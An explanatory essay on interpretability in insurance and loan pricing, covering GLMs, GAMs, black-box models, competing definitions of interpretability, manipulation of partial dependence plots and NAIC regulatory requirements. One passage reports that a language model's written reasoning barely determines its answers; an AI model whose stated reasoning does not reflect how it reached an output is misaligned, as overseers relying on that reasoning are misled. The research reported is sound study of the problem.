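# What interpretability means for high-stakes pricing

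## How a price is built and who has to understand it

Interpretability is how well people can understand the way a statistical model arrives at its output. In insurance and lending, that output is often a price, and someone has to be able to explain it. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, point out that the word still has no generally accepted definition.

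### From claims to a tariff

An insurer sells a policy before anyone knows how much it will cost in claims. Most motorists will have no accident in the coming year and a few will have an expensive one, so the premium has to rest on an average over similar people. Actuaries, the specialists who work out premiums, usually split that average into claim frequency and claim severity. Claim frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of insured time, normally measured in policy years, so a policy that starts on 1 October contributes a quarter of a unit to that calendar year. Claim severity is the average cost of one claim. Frequency times severity gives the expected claims cost for a year of cover, called the pure premium. If similar drivers make an average of 0.1 claims each per year and the average claim costs 5,000, the pure premium is 500. The insurer then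 adds expenses and profit, which can be left aside here.

*Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2020) recommends separate models for frequency and severity wherever the data allow it. A factor that makes claims less frequent but proportionally more expensive would show no effect in a model of the pure premium alone, and large random variation in claim size can hide a real effect on frequency.

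Suppose the base price is 500 for a reference customer, an experienced driver with an ordinary car. The tariff has two rating factors, which are inputs that change the price. Each has a relativity, the number that multiplies the price when a customer differs from the reference customer on that factor. The relativity is 1.8 for a young driver and 1.5 for a powerful car.

| | Ordinary car | Powerful car |
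|---|---|---|
| Experienced driver | 500 | 500 × 1.5 = 750 |
| Young driver | 500 × 1.8 = 900 | 500 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 1,350 |

Each relativity may itself be a product. If young drivers have 1.5 times as many claims, and each claim costs 1.2 times as much, their relativity is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8.

### The models behind the tariff

This little table is already a generalized linear model (GLM), the standard tool of insurance pricing since long before machine learning. The 2025 revision of the Goldburd monograph, *CAS Monograph No. 5*, is on the syllabus for Exam 8 of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body. A GLM has three parts. It assumes a probability distribution for the outcome, often the Poisson distribution for claim counts and the gamma distribution for claim sizes. It adds up a constant and one term per rating factor. And it connects the sum to the expected outcome through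 a link function, which in pricing is nearly always the natural logarithm. For the tariff above:

ln(price) = 6.215 + 0.588 × young + 0.405 × powerful

Here "young" and "powerful" equal 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The numbers are the logarithms of 500, 1.8 and 1.5. For a young driver with a powerful car the sum is 7.208, and the exponential of 7.208 is 1,350. The model adds on this logarithmic scale, the link scale, and the customer's bill shows multiplication. (The powerful car therefore costs the experienced driver 250 more and the young driver 450 more, although the model adds the same 0.405 for both.)

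Goldburd and colleagues give practical reasons for multiplying rating factors instead of adding them. A price built by multiplication can never turn negative. And a 10% surcharge for a traffic violation makes more sense than adding the same $500 to a $1,000 premium and a $10,000 one.

A GLM is inflexible with numeric factors. If driver's age is entered as a plain number, it gets one coefficient, so every additional year changes the price by the same percentage. But motor claim costs are typically highest for teenagers, fall through the twenties and thirties, and rise again in old age. An actuary can approximate this pattern by cutting age into bands or bending the line at chosen points, but has to do it by hand.

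The generalized additive model (GAM), introduced by the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, replaces the straight line with a curve fitted to the data. The formula becomes ln(price) = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(power), where each f is a shape function, usually a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. A reader can plot f₁ to see how age affects the price at every value. Any model whose link-scale prediction is a sum of separate functions of one or two rating factors is called an additive model. The GLM in the example is the simplest kind.

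A gradient boosting machine is built from small decision trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the driver under 25? is the car above a certain power?) that sorts policies into a handful of groups and assigns a number to each group. The procedure fits one tree, then fits a second to the errors of the first, and so on, and the prediction for a policy is the sum of its numbers from all the trees. Within a tree, later questions can depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the model can pick up combinations of factors without anybody having to specify them.

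A neural network passes the rating factors through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, and the last layer produces the prediction. Fitting adjusts all the weights together. The inner units compute new variables that blend age, region, car and other factors, and that no actuary defined or named. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) attributes the difficulty of interpreting these models to such learned features, which make it hard to work out how the original inputs jointly produced the prediction.

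Nothing in a boosting machine or a neural network, the models people call black boxes, is hidden from whoever owns the code. With a computer, they can follow a policy through every tree of a boosting machine and add up the numbers. They cannot easily get a general account of how age moves the price, because age appears in hundreds of places, each time mixed with something else. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, built a boosting machine with 1,000 trees to predict aircraft accidents and describe it as "close to impossible to explain". They also note that, with enough specially made variables, it could be rewritten as an extremely complicated GLM. The two kinds of model therefore differ largely in size and in how entangled their variables are. Laub and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition of a black box, which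 covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. Under the second part of that definition, even the four-cell tariff is a black box to a customer if the insurer keeps it secret.

### Comparing models

A flexible model can reproduce the data it was fitted to almost perfectly by memorising accidents that happened by chance. This is overfitting, and modellers address it by dividing the data into three sets. They use training data to estimate the coefficients, trees or weights, and validation data to choose between versions of the model, such as those with different numbers of trees. They use test data only at the end, to estimate how the model will perform on new customers. Laub and colleagues split their data 60:20:20, while Goldburd and colleagues mention 40:30:30 as typical.

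It is easy to break the rule that test data must be kept out of model building. Chalk and colleagues have seen practitioners take a quick look at the test data to settle a hard decision, after which the data could no longer provide an independent test. A random split can also fail, because one storm produces many claims in the same area. If some of those claims are in the training set and others are in the test set, the test overstates how well the model predicts new events. Setting aside whole years for testing avoids most of this problem.

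The two monographs disagree about cross-validation, in which the modeller divides the data into, say, seven parts, fits the model seven times, each time leaving out a different part to test it on, and averages the seven scores. Goldburd and colleagues think it has limited use in insurance because actuaries choose variables by hand, using judgement, and nobody will repeat that work seven times. Chalk and colleagues accept the objection but automate the choice of variables, so that each of the seven fits includes that step.

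The score usually comes from the likelihood, the probability the model gave to the outcomes that occurred. The negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability with the sign flipped, so it is higher when the model gave those outcomes a lower probability. Deviance is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of a perfect model, which predicts every outcome exactly, and that of the model being examined. Lower is better for both, and they rank models identically on the same data with the same assumed distribution.

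Chalk and colleagues give an example with four policies. The first two had no claims and the last two had one each, and the model predicted 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 claims. Under the Poisson distribution, leaving out a constant, the model's log-likelihood is −2.734. A model with no rating factors, which predicts the average of 0.5 for every policy, gets −3.386, and a perfect model gets −2. Deviance is twice the gap between a model's log-likelihood and the perfect model's, so it is about 1.47 for the model with rating factors and 2.77 for the one without. The rating factors therefore remove 47% of the deviance.

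No real motor tariff comes anywhere near 47%. When Chalk and colleagues simulated motor claims, and so knew the true frequency of every policy, the true frequencies themselves removed only 5.1%. The rest was luck. Richman and colleagues report results of the same order for French motor liability insurance, with about 610,000 records to learn from and 67,801 for testing:

| Model | Fitted parameters | Test deviance (hundredths) | Deviance removed |
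|---|---|---|---|
| No rating factors | 1 | 25.445 | 0% |
| GLM | 50 | 24.102 | 5.3% |
| GAM | about 67 | 23.956 | 5.9% |
| Neural network, average of ten | 792 each | 23.783 | 6.5% |

The accuracy gap between the readable models and the network is small and varies by dataset. On car-insurance claim frequency, *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) reports no model clearly more accurate than the rest. On the aircraft data, the GLM trailed the boosting machine by about 10%.

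### Loans

Loan pricing has the same structure. The lender estimates the probability that a borrower will default (fail to repay) and multiplies it by the amount it would then lose. For a loan of 10,000 with a 4% probability of default and a loss of 60% of the balance on default, the expected loss is 240. The interest has to cover this and the lender's own cost of funds. A GLM can predict the probability of a yes-or-no event such as default by using a different link, the logarithm of the odds. Relativities then multiply the odds, whereas in the motor tariff they multiply an amount of money. A factor of 1.5 raises the odds from 4 to 96 up to 6 to 96, which raises the probability from 4% to about 5.9%.

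### The readers

In *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019) ask for pricing models that insurers can easily explain to all stakeholders, but those stakeholders want different things.

The actuary needs to find and fix mistakes. In the first GLM that Chalk and colleagues fitted to the aircraft data, one small category of owner had a coefficient of −12.756. This is equivalent to a relativity of about three millionths, so the model would have set premiums for those aircraft at almost nothing, almost certainly because the data contained no accidents among them. Anyone reading down the column of coefficients can spot the error, and in the rating table of a later model the same category has a relativity of 1. A tariff can be long and still be readable. A table of American zip codes can have more than 30,000 rows,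 and Chalk and colleagues suggest sorting the codes into about a hundred groups, so that underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, can argue about whether a place belongs in its group.

The supervisor, the public authority that oversees insurers, needs to know which factors enter the price and how strongly. Some factors are forbidden (several American states ban the use of credit scores in setting premiums, for example), and a permitted factor can stand in for a forbidden one. How much an insurer must disclose depends on the jurisdiction.

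Customers want to know why their premium is what it is, and perhaps what would lower it. They have little use for the whole model. Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why the same insurance risk can now produce very different prices* that an insurer can state a premium exactly and still struggle to explain it. Rodriguez cites an Australian review of online motor insurance applications at 13 insurers with 58 brands. It found that some companies could not show how certain questions affected their decisions, and that customers who were turned down often got vague explanations.

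The company also has validators, employees who check models their colleagues built. *CAS Monograph No. 5* notes that one of its authors does this at the insurer AIG. Validators need documentation, test data the builders never used, and a way to check whether the model is stable. They can refit a GLM to one year of claims at a time and see whether the relativity for young drivers drifts.

### Why the stakes are high

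Customers need to understand how they are priced because the result can have serious consequences for them. Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, so someone who finds the premium too high cannot legally drive without it. A refused or expensive loan can determine where someone lives.

A pricing error can also hurt the insurer, though less obviously. Suppose an error puts the young driver's relativity at 1.2 when it should be 1.8. A young driver with an ordinary car now pays 600 for cover that costs the insurer 900 on average, while competitors charge 900. If a thousand young drivers find the lower price, directly or through comparison websites, and buy, the insurer can expect to lose 300,000 a year on them. The test score may not have revealed the error, because a group that is small in the old data hardly affects an average. Chalk and colleagues warn that losses from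 one such error may well exceed everything gained from months of modelling. They advise insurers to compare proposed prices segment by segment before launch and to monitor who is buying afterwards.

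## Competing definitions of interpretability

A definition of interpretability helps an insurer only if people can use it to decide which pricing models are interpretable. Researchers have proposed more than half a dozen definitions since 2016, and a model can be interpretable under one but not another.

### Definitions that start from a person

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to ...", a definition that later writers commonly cite. It doesn't specify which human, or how to check that they understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore describe three kinds of test, from most to least demanding. In the first, specialists do their real job with and without the explanation. Underwriters, for example, might search a proposed tariff for mistakes, and the explanation passes if it helps them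 find more. The second gives lay people a simplified task, such as using an explanation to predict the model's price for a new customer, or to identify what would have to change about the customer to lower that price. The third involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of terms in the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it.

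They thought the field had skipped that step. Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as decision trees, and then compete to build the most accurate model in that class. This relied on "you'll know it when you see it", which could not settle, for instance, whether a model with few rating factors is more interpretable than one that justifies each price by pointing to a few similar customers.

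Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs to be interpretable when nobody can fully specify what it should achieve. Software that sorts letters by postal code does not need to be, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the results. An insurer can compute a pricing model's test score, but no formula covers everything the insurer means by a fair and lawful price, so somebody has to examine the model's reasoning and judge its prices.

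Laub and colleagues report the usual objection that "understandable" is subjective, so two people can disagree about the same model with no way to settle it. For example, one can explain in a few sentences how a neural network works in general, but almost everyone still regards it as a black box.

*Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, gives two shorter definitions. The first, which Molnar takes from the computer scientist Tim Miller, is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. The second is the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. In pricing, people can easily have one ability without the other. Someone who learns that a speeding fine raised their premium understands a cause but cannot predict the amount. A broker who has seen thousands of quotes may predict the amount quite well without knowing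 the cause.

### Definitions that start from the model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and proposed that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which one they mean. Three of the ideas concern transparency, or how the model works.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time, as a person easily can with the four-cell tariff. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as the relativity of 1.8 for young drivers does. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model will arrive at one unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern neural networks.

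Lipton's unpopular conclusion was that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Opinions differ on what counts as "reasonable" time, but only within a certain range, because human attention is so limited. Decomposability has a weakness too, since a coefficient's meaning can change when other variables enter or leave the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A relativity for powerful cars could shift in the same way if the actuary left out the driver's age.

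Neither simulatability nor decomposability has a standard measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that earlier researchers had measured simulatability as the distance between a person's estimate of a linear model's output and the true output. Its own survey used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed within an interval. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's levels while calling interpretability "an ill-defined concept". It keeps ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, a proxy of the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to validate before using.

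Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, shifted attention from the model to explanations of it. They judge an explanation on three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the world. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the explanation describes what the model learned. Relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

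Separating predictive accuracy from descriptive accuracy is useful in pricing because either can fail without the other. Suppose a GLM fits a single straight line to driver's age. A chart of that line describes the model perfectly but misleads anyone who wants to know about old drivers, whose costs rise again. A boosting machine may have learned the rise, while a crude chart of the machine leaves it out. Murdoch and colleagues add that nobody should interpret coefficients that change when the data change slightly, and that auditors checking for unfairness may reasonably put descriptive accuracy ahead of predictive accuracy. They set no minimum for any of the criteria, so their framework is better suited to ranking explanations of a model than to passing or failing them.

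Thampi (2022) defines interpretability as "understanding the cause and effect within an AI system". *Path to explainable AI*, a chapter of a Manning textbook, describes this as four abilities: people can consistently estimate what the model will predict, understand how it reached the prediction, understand how the prediction changes when the inputs or settings change, and tell when the model has made a mistake. Laub and colleagues borrowed the phrase "cause and effect" for their definition of an interpretable pricing model.

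Thampi's causes are causes inside the model. If changing the age from 22 to 30 lowers the predicted claims, age is a cause, whether or not growing older makes anyone drive better. The ability to recognise mistakes is different because it requires knowledge that no model contains. Chalk and colleagues found a relativity of three millionths, which looked wrong only to a reader who knew that every kind of aircraft owner sometimes has accidents.

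### Formal definitions

None of these definitions tells an engineer what to build. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, made that complaint and offered a definition in mathematical form. A model is interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, the model computes its output and somebody translates the output into the user's terms. On the other, somebody translates the inputs into the user's terms and the user works out the answer unaided. In symbols, with m for the model, h for the user's reasoning and τ for the translation:

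τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

In the previous section's tariff, a young driver with a powerful car has inputs 1 and 1. The model adds up its terms and gets 7.208, which converts to a price of 1,350. The user translates the same inputs into "young" and "powerful", multiplies 500 by 1.8 and 1.5, and also gets 1,350. If both calculations give the same price for each of the four kinds of customer, the tariff passes the test.

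Under this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, because some user and some translation would make the routes agree. Interpretability comes in degrees, since the routes may agree for some customers and not for others. Checking every case is infeasible for realistic models, because 30 yes-or-no rating factors produce more than a billion kinds of customer. Barbiero and colleagues get around this by checking agreement on a smaller set of concepts that carry all the information the prediction needs. The translation must also preserve meaning, so that a word refers to the same things for the model and the user. This condition fails if "experienced" means ten years with a licence in the model but customers take it to mean over 40.

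*Position* (2026), a paper with Barbiero as corresponding author, then proposed to characterise interpretable models by four symmetries. A symmetry is a kind of change that leaves some property as it was. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, developed the idea for a particular sort of user, one who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited time and computing power. They start from three premises about what such a user needs:

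- **Concept alignment.** The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If the user judges one car more powerful than another, the model's "power" must rank the two cars the same way.
- **Concept-prediction dependency.** The concepts alone fix the output. Two customers who match on every concept must get the same price.
- **Hypothesis space alignment.** The model combines the concepts only in ways the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions is perfectly well defined and no person can use it.

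Each premise becomes a numerical condition that a researcher can measure or build into a model. Barbiero and colleagues applied the dependency condition to the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 writes alongside its answers. The violation was consistently above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (the answer depends on the reasoning alone) to 1 (it does not depend on the reasoning at all). An explanation that accompanies an output may therefore have little to do with how the model produced it.

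Their boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". This seems at first to conflict with their own mathematics, since concepts computed from the input cannot contain more information about the outcome than the input does, and restricting how the model combines them can only lose more. To recover the loss, they add a residual, a second component that takes the full input and learns whatever the readable component missed. They train it so that switching it off leaves exactly the readable model they would have got without it. They also want a change in a concept to move the full prediction by the same amount as it moves the readable one.

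In experiments on language models, the version with concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) more than ten times that of an ordinary model, and adding a residual closed most of the gap. In pricing, the equivalent would be a readable tariff multiplied by a black-box correction that makes it more accurate. An actuary could say exactly how an extra year of age changes the price, but not why two customers who match on every named factor pay different amounts.

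Barbiero and colleagues wrote the 2025 paper partly to dispute Murphy (2023), who claimed that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. Their work weakens Murphy's claim less than it appears to. Both formal definitions leave the user unspecified, and the 2026 paper compares changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different geometry. The definitions give every field a common template, but they can't be used to judge whether a given motor tariff is interpretable until somebody has described the reader and chosen the concepts. This is close to what Murphy's claim would lead one to expect.

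### Interpretation, explanation and disclosure

Writers also disagree about whether "explainable" means the same thing as "interpretable". Molnar uses the words interchangeably. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Cynthia Rudin co-wrote, says that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no explaining. People can read an inherently interpretable model from its own form, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model and is often an approximation.

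Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*) argue that interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns whether people can connect that structure to what their field already knows. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, though it would no longer fit what physicists know. By these definitions, an insurance pricing curve that charges drivers aged 47 more than those aged 46 or 48 is interpretable, because anyone can see the bump. It is explainable only if somebody knows a reason for the bump. "Explainable" is therefore a higher standard than "interpretable" for these physicists and a lower one for Rudin, so a regulation or contract that uses either word without defining it is open to dispute.

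Disclosure, meaning whether the people affected are allowed to see the model, is a separate matter. Rudin's standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A model of three simple rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. There is no clear business case for selling three rules that anyone could copy, so the company has a reason to keep its method secret.

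Secrecy can also have a better justification when applicants could manipulate a model's inputs. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a motive. Some of the inputs are easy to manipulate. For example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them look safer without improving their ability to repay. A lender might therefore reasonably show the whole model to its supervisor and only part of it to applicants.

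### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and instead build models that don't need a second model to explain them. Rudin first argues that these models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables, then turns to the explanations themselves.

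An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of customers, it is wrong for one in ten, and customers have no way of knowing which group they are in. An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers but be mistaken about how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

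Two further objections concern the people who use the output. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and judges who cannot see inside it may not know that they have to account for this themselves. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. With an added explanation, anyone looking for the error has to search two models instead of one.

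Lipton is less hostile to explanations given after the fact, since people explain their own decisions that way. A doctor who justifies a diagnosis by citing similar cases tells a colleague something useful without describing how the brain works. Rudin's argument about perfect agreement also has a gap, because a statement can cover only part of a model and still be exactly true. For example, "The average predicted claim frequency for our 22-year-old customers is 0.14" is either true or false of any black box, however complicated. Rudin would call such statements summaries of predictions and reserve the word "explanation" for something better. That seems right as vocabulary, but it leaves open whether an insurer or a supervisor can safely rely on accurate summaries.

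Both regulators and practitioners recommend the partial dependence plot for insurance models. To draw one for age, an analyst takes every policy in the portfolio, sets the driver's age to 20, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the model's predictions. The analyst repeats this for 21, 22 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. If the model is additive, the curve matches its shape function for age up to a constant. For other models the average can mislead. A flat curve may mean that age has no effect, or that it raises the price for half of the customers and lowers it for the other half. The average also includes predictions for customers who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 40 years.

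Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed that a dishonest insurer could exploit these impossible customers. Their altered model keeps the original predictions for realistic customers and returns made-up values for the impossible ones, chosen to give the average the insurer wants. They tested it on a boosting machine that predicted claim frequency from 14 rating factors for 99,918 French motor policies. The plot showed the effect of age before the change and was nearly flat afterwards, although almost every real customer's prediction stayed the same. One altered model could flatten the curves for age and vehicle value at the same time.

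Age is an easy target because it correlates strongly with how long someone has held a licence (0.92 in these data). But strong correlation was not necessary. In a simulation with six variables and correlations of only 0.3 between them, Xin and colleagues left 92% of the predictions unchanged while nearly flattening the curve of a variable that mattered and producing a steep slope for one that had no effect.

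The attack depends on the supervisor being unable to inspect the code, and the made-up values may be implausible enough to reveal the manipulation. Flattening a curve further also requires changing more real predictions. Xin and colleagues recommend drawing a separate line for each policy as well as the average. This exposed the manipulation in their tests, but only when they drew every line. Bands showing the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. They also suggest fitting a generalized additive model to the same predictions and treating any disagreement with the plots as a reason for suspicion. They advise most firmly against ever accepting a partial dependence plot as proof that a price does not discriminate.

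Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) argue in *From Explaining to Enabling* that insurers are unlikely to replace validated, better-performing models solely to communicate with policyholders, so customers need explanations that work for whatever model the insurer already has, including a black box. They give no evidence for the premise about insurers, but it is plausible because a new model requires new validation and, in many places, new paperwork for the supervisor.

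That reply addresses only customers, however. Even if customers can manage without a readable model, actuaries still want one to find mistakes, and supervisors to find forbidden factors. Huang, who co-wrote both papers, joined Xin and Hooker in advising companies to rely on interpretation tools for black boxes only where accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is relatively low. Consumer motor insurance hardly fits that description, because black boxes are only slightly more accurate than readable models and supervisors have a considerable interest in reading the model.

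### Four hard cases

Four models show how far the definitions disagree. The first is a GLM with 500 terms, all of them meaningful. The second is a lender's secret scorecard that adds up points for six answers. The third is an insurer's decision tree with only three splits, on variables labelled V4 and V17 that a data vendor supplies without saying what they measure. The fourth is a boosting machine with an attribution chart for each customer that divides the price among the rating factors. The table shows whether each model is interpretable under each definition. It assumes the reader is an actuary, except for the scorecard, where the reader is a customer who cannot see it.

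| Definition | 500-term GLM | Secret scorecard | Tree on V4 and V17 | Boosting machine with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable to a human | Depends on the test | Fails | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
| Lipton: simulatability | Fails | Fails until disclosed | Passes | Fails |
| Lipton: decomposability | Passes | Fails until disclosed | Fails | Fails |
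| Murdoch and colleagues: accurate, relevant account | Passes | Fails on relevancy | Fails on relevancy | Depends on the chart |
| Thampi: cause and effect | Mostly passes | Fails | Partly passes | Fails |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2025): two routes agree | Passes with a computer | Fails | Passes trivially | Partly passes at best |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2026): three premises | Fails on complexity | Fails until disclosed | Fails on concepts | Fails on complexity |

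Whether the GLM counts as interpretable depends on what its 500 terms are. If they are 500 separate measurements, nobody will work out a price by hand. If they are the levels of 15 rating factors, a customer's price takes 15 look-ups and a few multiplications, although the complete table is still too long to hold in mind. Lipton saw the same ambiguity in decision trees, where the whole tree can be enormous but the path for one case short. An actuary checking only the relativity for one make of car does not need to hold the whole table in mind.

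Under most of the definitions, whether the scorecard is interpretable depends on the reader's access to it, not on the model itself. The lender's own staff would judge it interpretable on every row. Gambhir and colleagues classify proprietary systems as neither interpretable nor explainable because users cannot access them. A persistent applicant could reconstruct the points by submitting many slightly different applications, though this would be of little help to someone the lender has just refused. Barbiero and colleagues hold that any function is interpretable in principle in this sense.

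The tree is the best argument against measuring interpretability by size. Anyone can follow its three questions, and the actuary can predict every output and say exactly what happens when V17 rises. But the actuary cannot tell whether the answers are sensible, or whether V17 is a proxy for a forbidden factor such as ethnicity. Lipton's decomposability explicitly rules out anonymous inputs. The tree technically satisfies the two-route definition, because the user can memorize the rule for V17, unless the definition also requires that translations preserve meaning.

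The boosting machine's chart looks the most persuasive of the four. SHAP, a common method for producing such charts, divides one prediction among the factors so that the parts add up to the whole. Fernandes Machado and Huang object that this describes the prediction a customer received but doesn't tell the customer what would have changed it. Suppose the machine charges 500 and adds 300 only if the driver is young and the car is powerful. Neither factor raises the price alone, so SHAP assigns 150 to each when the reference is an older driver of an ordinary car. The amounts add up correctly, but a young driver who reads the chart and switches to an ordinary car will expect to save 150 and will save 300.

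## What regulators, statutes and courts require

What the law counts as an adequate explanation depends mostly on who is entitled to it. An American insurance regulator can ask for every coefficient in a pricing model, while a rejected borrower can demand only the main reasons for the decision. Few of the rules define "explainable", and most let companies choose the type of model. Two American rules, however, one for health insurance and one for credit scoring, fix part of the model itself.

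### American rate filings

In the United States, states regulate insurance. Many states require insurers to file their rates, and some states must approve rates before insurers may use them. The usual legal standard is that rates must not be inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory. Interpretability is not part of that standard, but a regulator who cannot follow a model will struggle to judge whether its rates comply.

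State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in April 2021 adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models. The NAIC (2025) reprinted it in a draft manual for its own review staff. The white paper has no legal force. It lists information that a regulator may want about a GLM for private motor or home insurance. Each item is ranked from level 1, needed to begin a review, to level 4, typically requested only when serious concerns remain. The NAIC expects insurers to already have more than half of this information on file.

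| What a regulator may request | Level |
|---|---|
| All rating factors, described in plain language | 1 |
| The purpose and effect of each interaction | 1 |
| The coefficients needed to price any real or hypothetical customer | 2 |
| How each factor relates to the risk of loss, and whether the model agrees with the expected direction | 2 |
| Why an increase in each factor should raise or lower the prediction | 3 |
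| How the insurer decided which interactions to include | 3 |
| How much the premium moves when one characteristic changes slightly | 3 |
| A means of calculating the premium a customer pays | 3 |
| The five factors that cause the largest swings in renewal premiums | 4 |
| Factors the insurer considered and rejected | 4 |

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of factors. Thirty factors make 435 pairs, too many for a regulator to ask about each one. The NAIC therefore advises regulators to focus on why the insurer included the interactions it did. Regulators may reasonably ask about a missing interaction if it is common in similar filings and known to predict claims well.

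The NAIC wants insurers to explain the direction of a rating factor's effect with more than correlation, but calls proof of causation "neither practical nor expected". NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, had objected that a draft of the white paper required insurers to show causation or intuitiveness for every rating factor, with no basis in law. In the adopted text, the NAIC asks for a "rational explanation", recommends closer scrutiny if the insurer has none, and leaves guidance on causality versus correlation for later.

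The white paper also gives regulators a rough check for reversed effects. They compare a factor's relativity in the model with the relativity calculated from that factor alone. If the single-factor relativity is 1.5 and the model's is 1.25, accounting for other factors may plausibly explain the difference. If the single-factor relativity is 0.7 and the model's is 1.25, a group with below-average claims is paying a surcharge, and the regulator may ask why.

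The first part of the request for five factors concerns changes in premium at renewal, so a factor that dominates the price but has the same relativities as last year does not appear. The second part asks for the factors with the largest spread of impact, which comes closer to a ranking of what matters most in the model, though the NAIC does not define "impact". California's motor insurance rules rank factors by weight. The NAIC white paper lists tools for identifying the most important characteristics behind a premium among the topics left for later.

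To check how sensitive prices are to small changes in a factor, the NAIC suggests plotting the factor's relativities and looking for large differences between adjacent ones. It sets no limit on these differences and leaves the regulator to decide whether they are reasonable and supported by enough data.

In *Appendix B-GAM* (2023), the NAIC added a version of the list for generalized additive models. A smooth curve may have many coefficients that mean little individually, so regulators look at a plot of the curve with uncertainty bands. They judge whether its shape is intuitive and whether it behaves sensibly where data are thin. They also check whether a horizontal line could fit inside the bands from end to end, in which case the factor may have no real effect. For interactions, the NAIC suggests heat maps or three-dimensional plots. It puts curve inspection at level 1, whereas a GLM's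 sensitivity to small changes is at level 3.

None of this rules out a black box. The NAIC drafted its *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. Still, several requests are much easier to meet with an additive model. An insurer can hand over a calculator for any model, and the regulator can use it to test small changes one at a time. But the regulator can be sure that a change tested on one customer has the same effect on others only if the model is additive, and even then not for the interactions the insurer has listed.

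Customers receive much less information than regulators do. Insurers are expected to give regulators enough information to explain large premium changes to individual policyholders. Regulators may also need to ask how customers can check and correct data from outside sources. The model may stay confidential, depending on state law, and only regulators can read the NAIC staff's reviews.

### The NAIC's AI pilot

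American regulators learn about models through rate filings and through examinations of a company's conduct or finances. The NAIC has been developing a questionnaire on AI for these examinations. Twelve states piloted it from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. Before the pilot began, insurers' trade groups complained in a joint letter, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, which could apparently face penalties for what it revealed.

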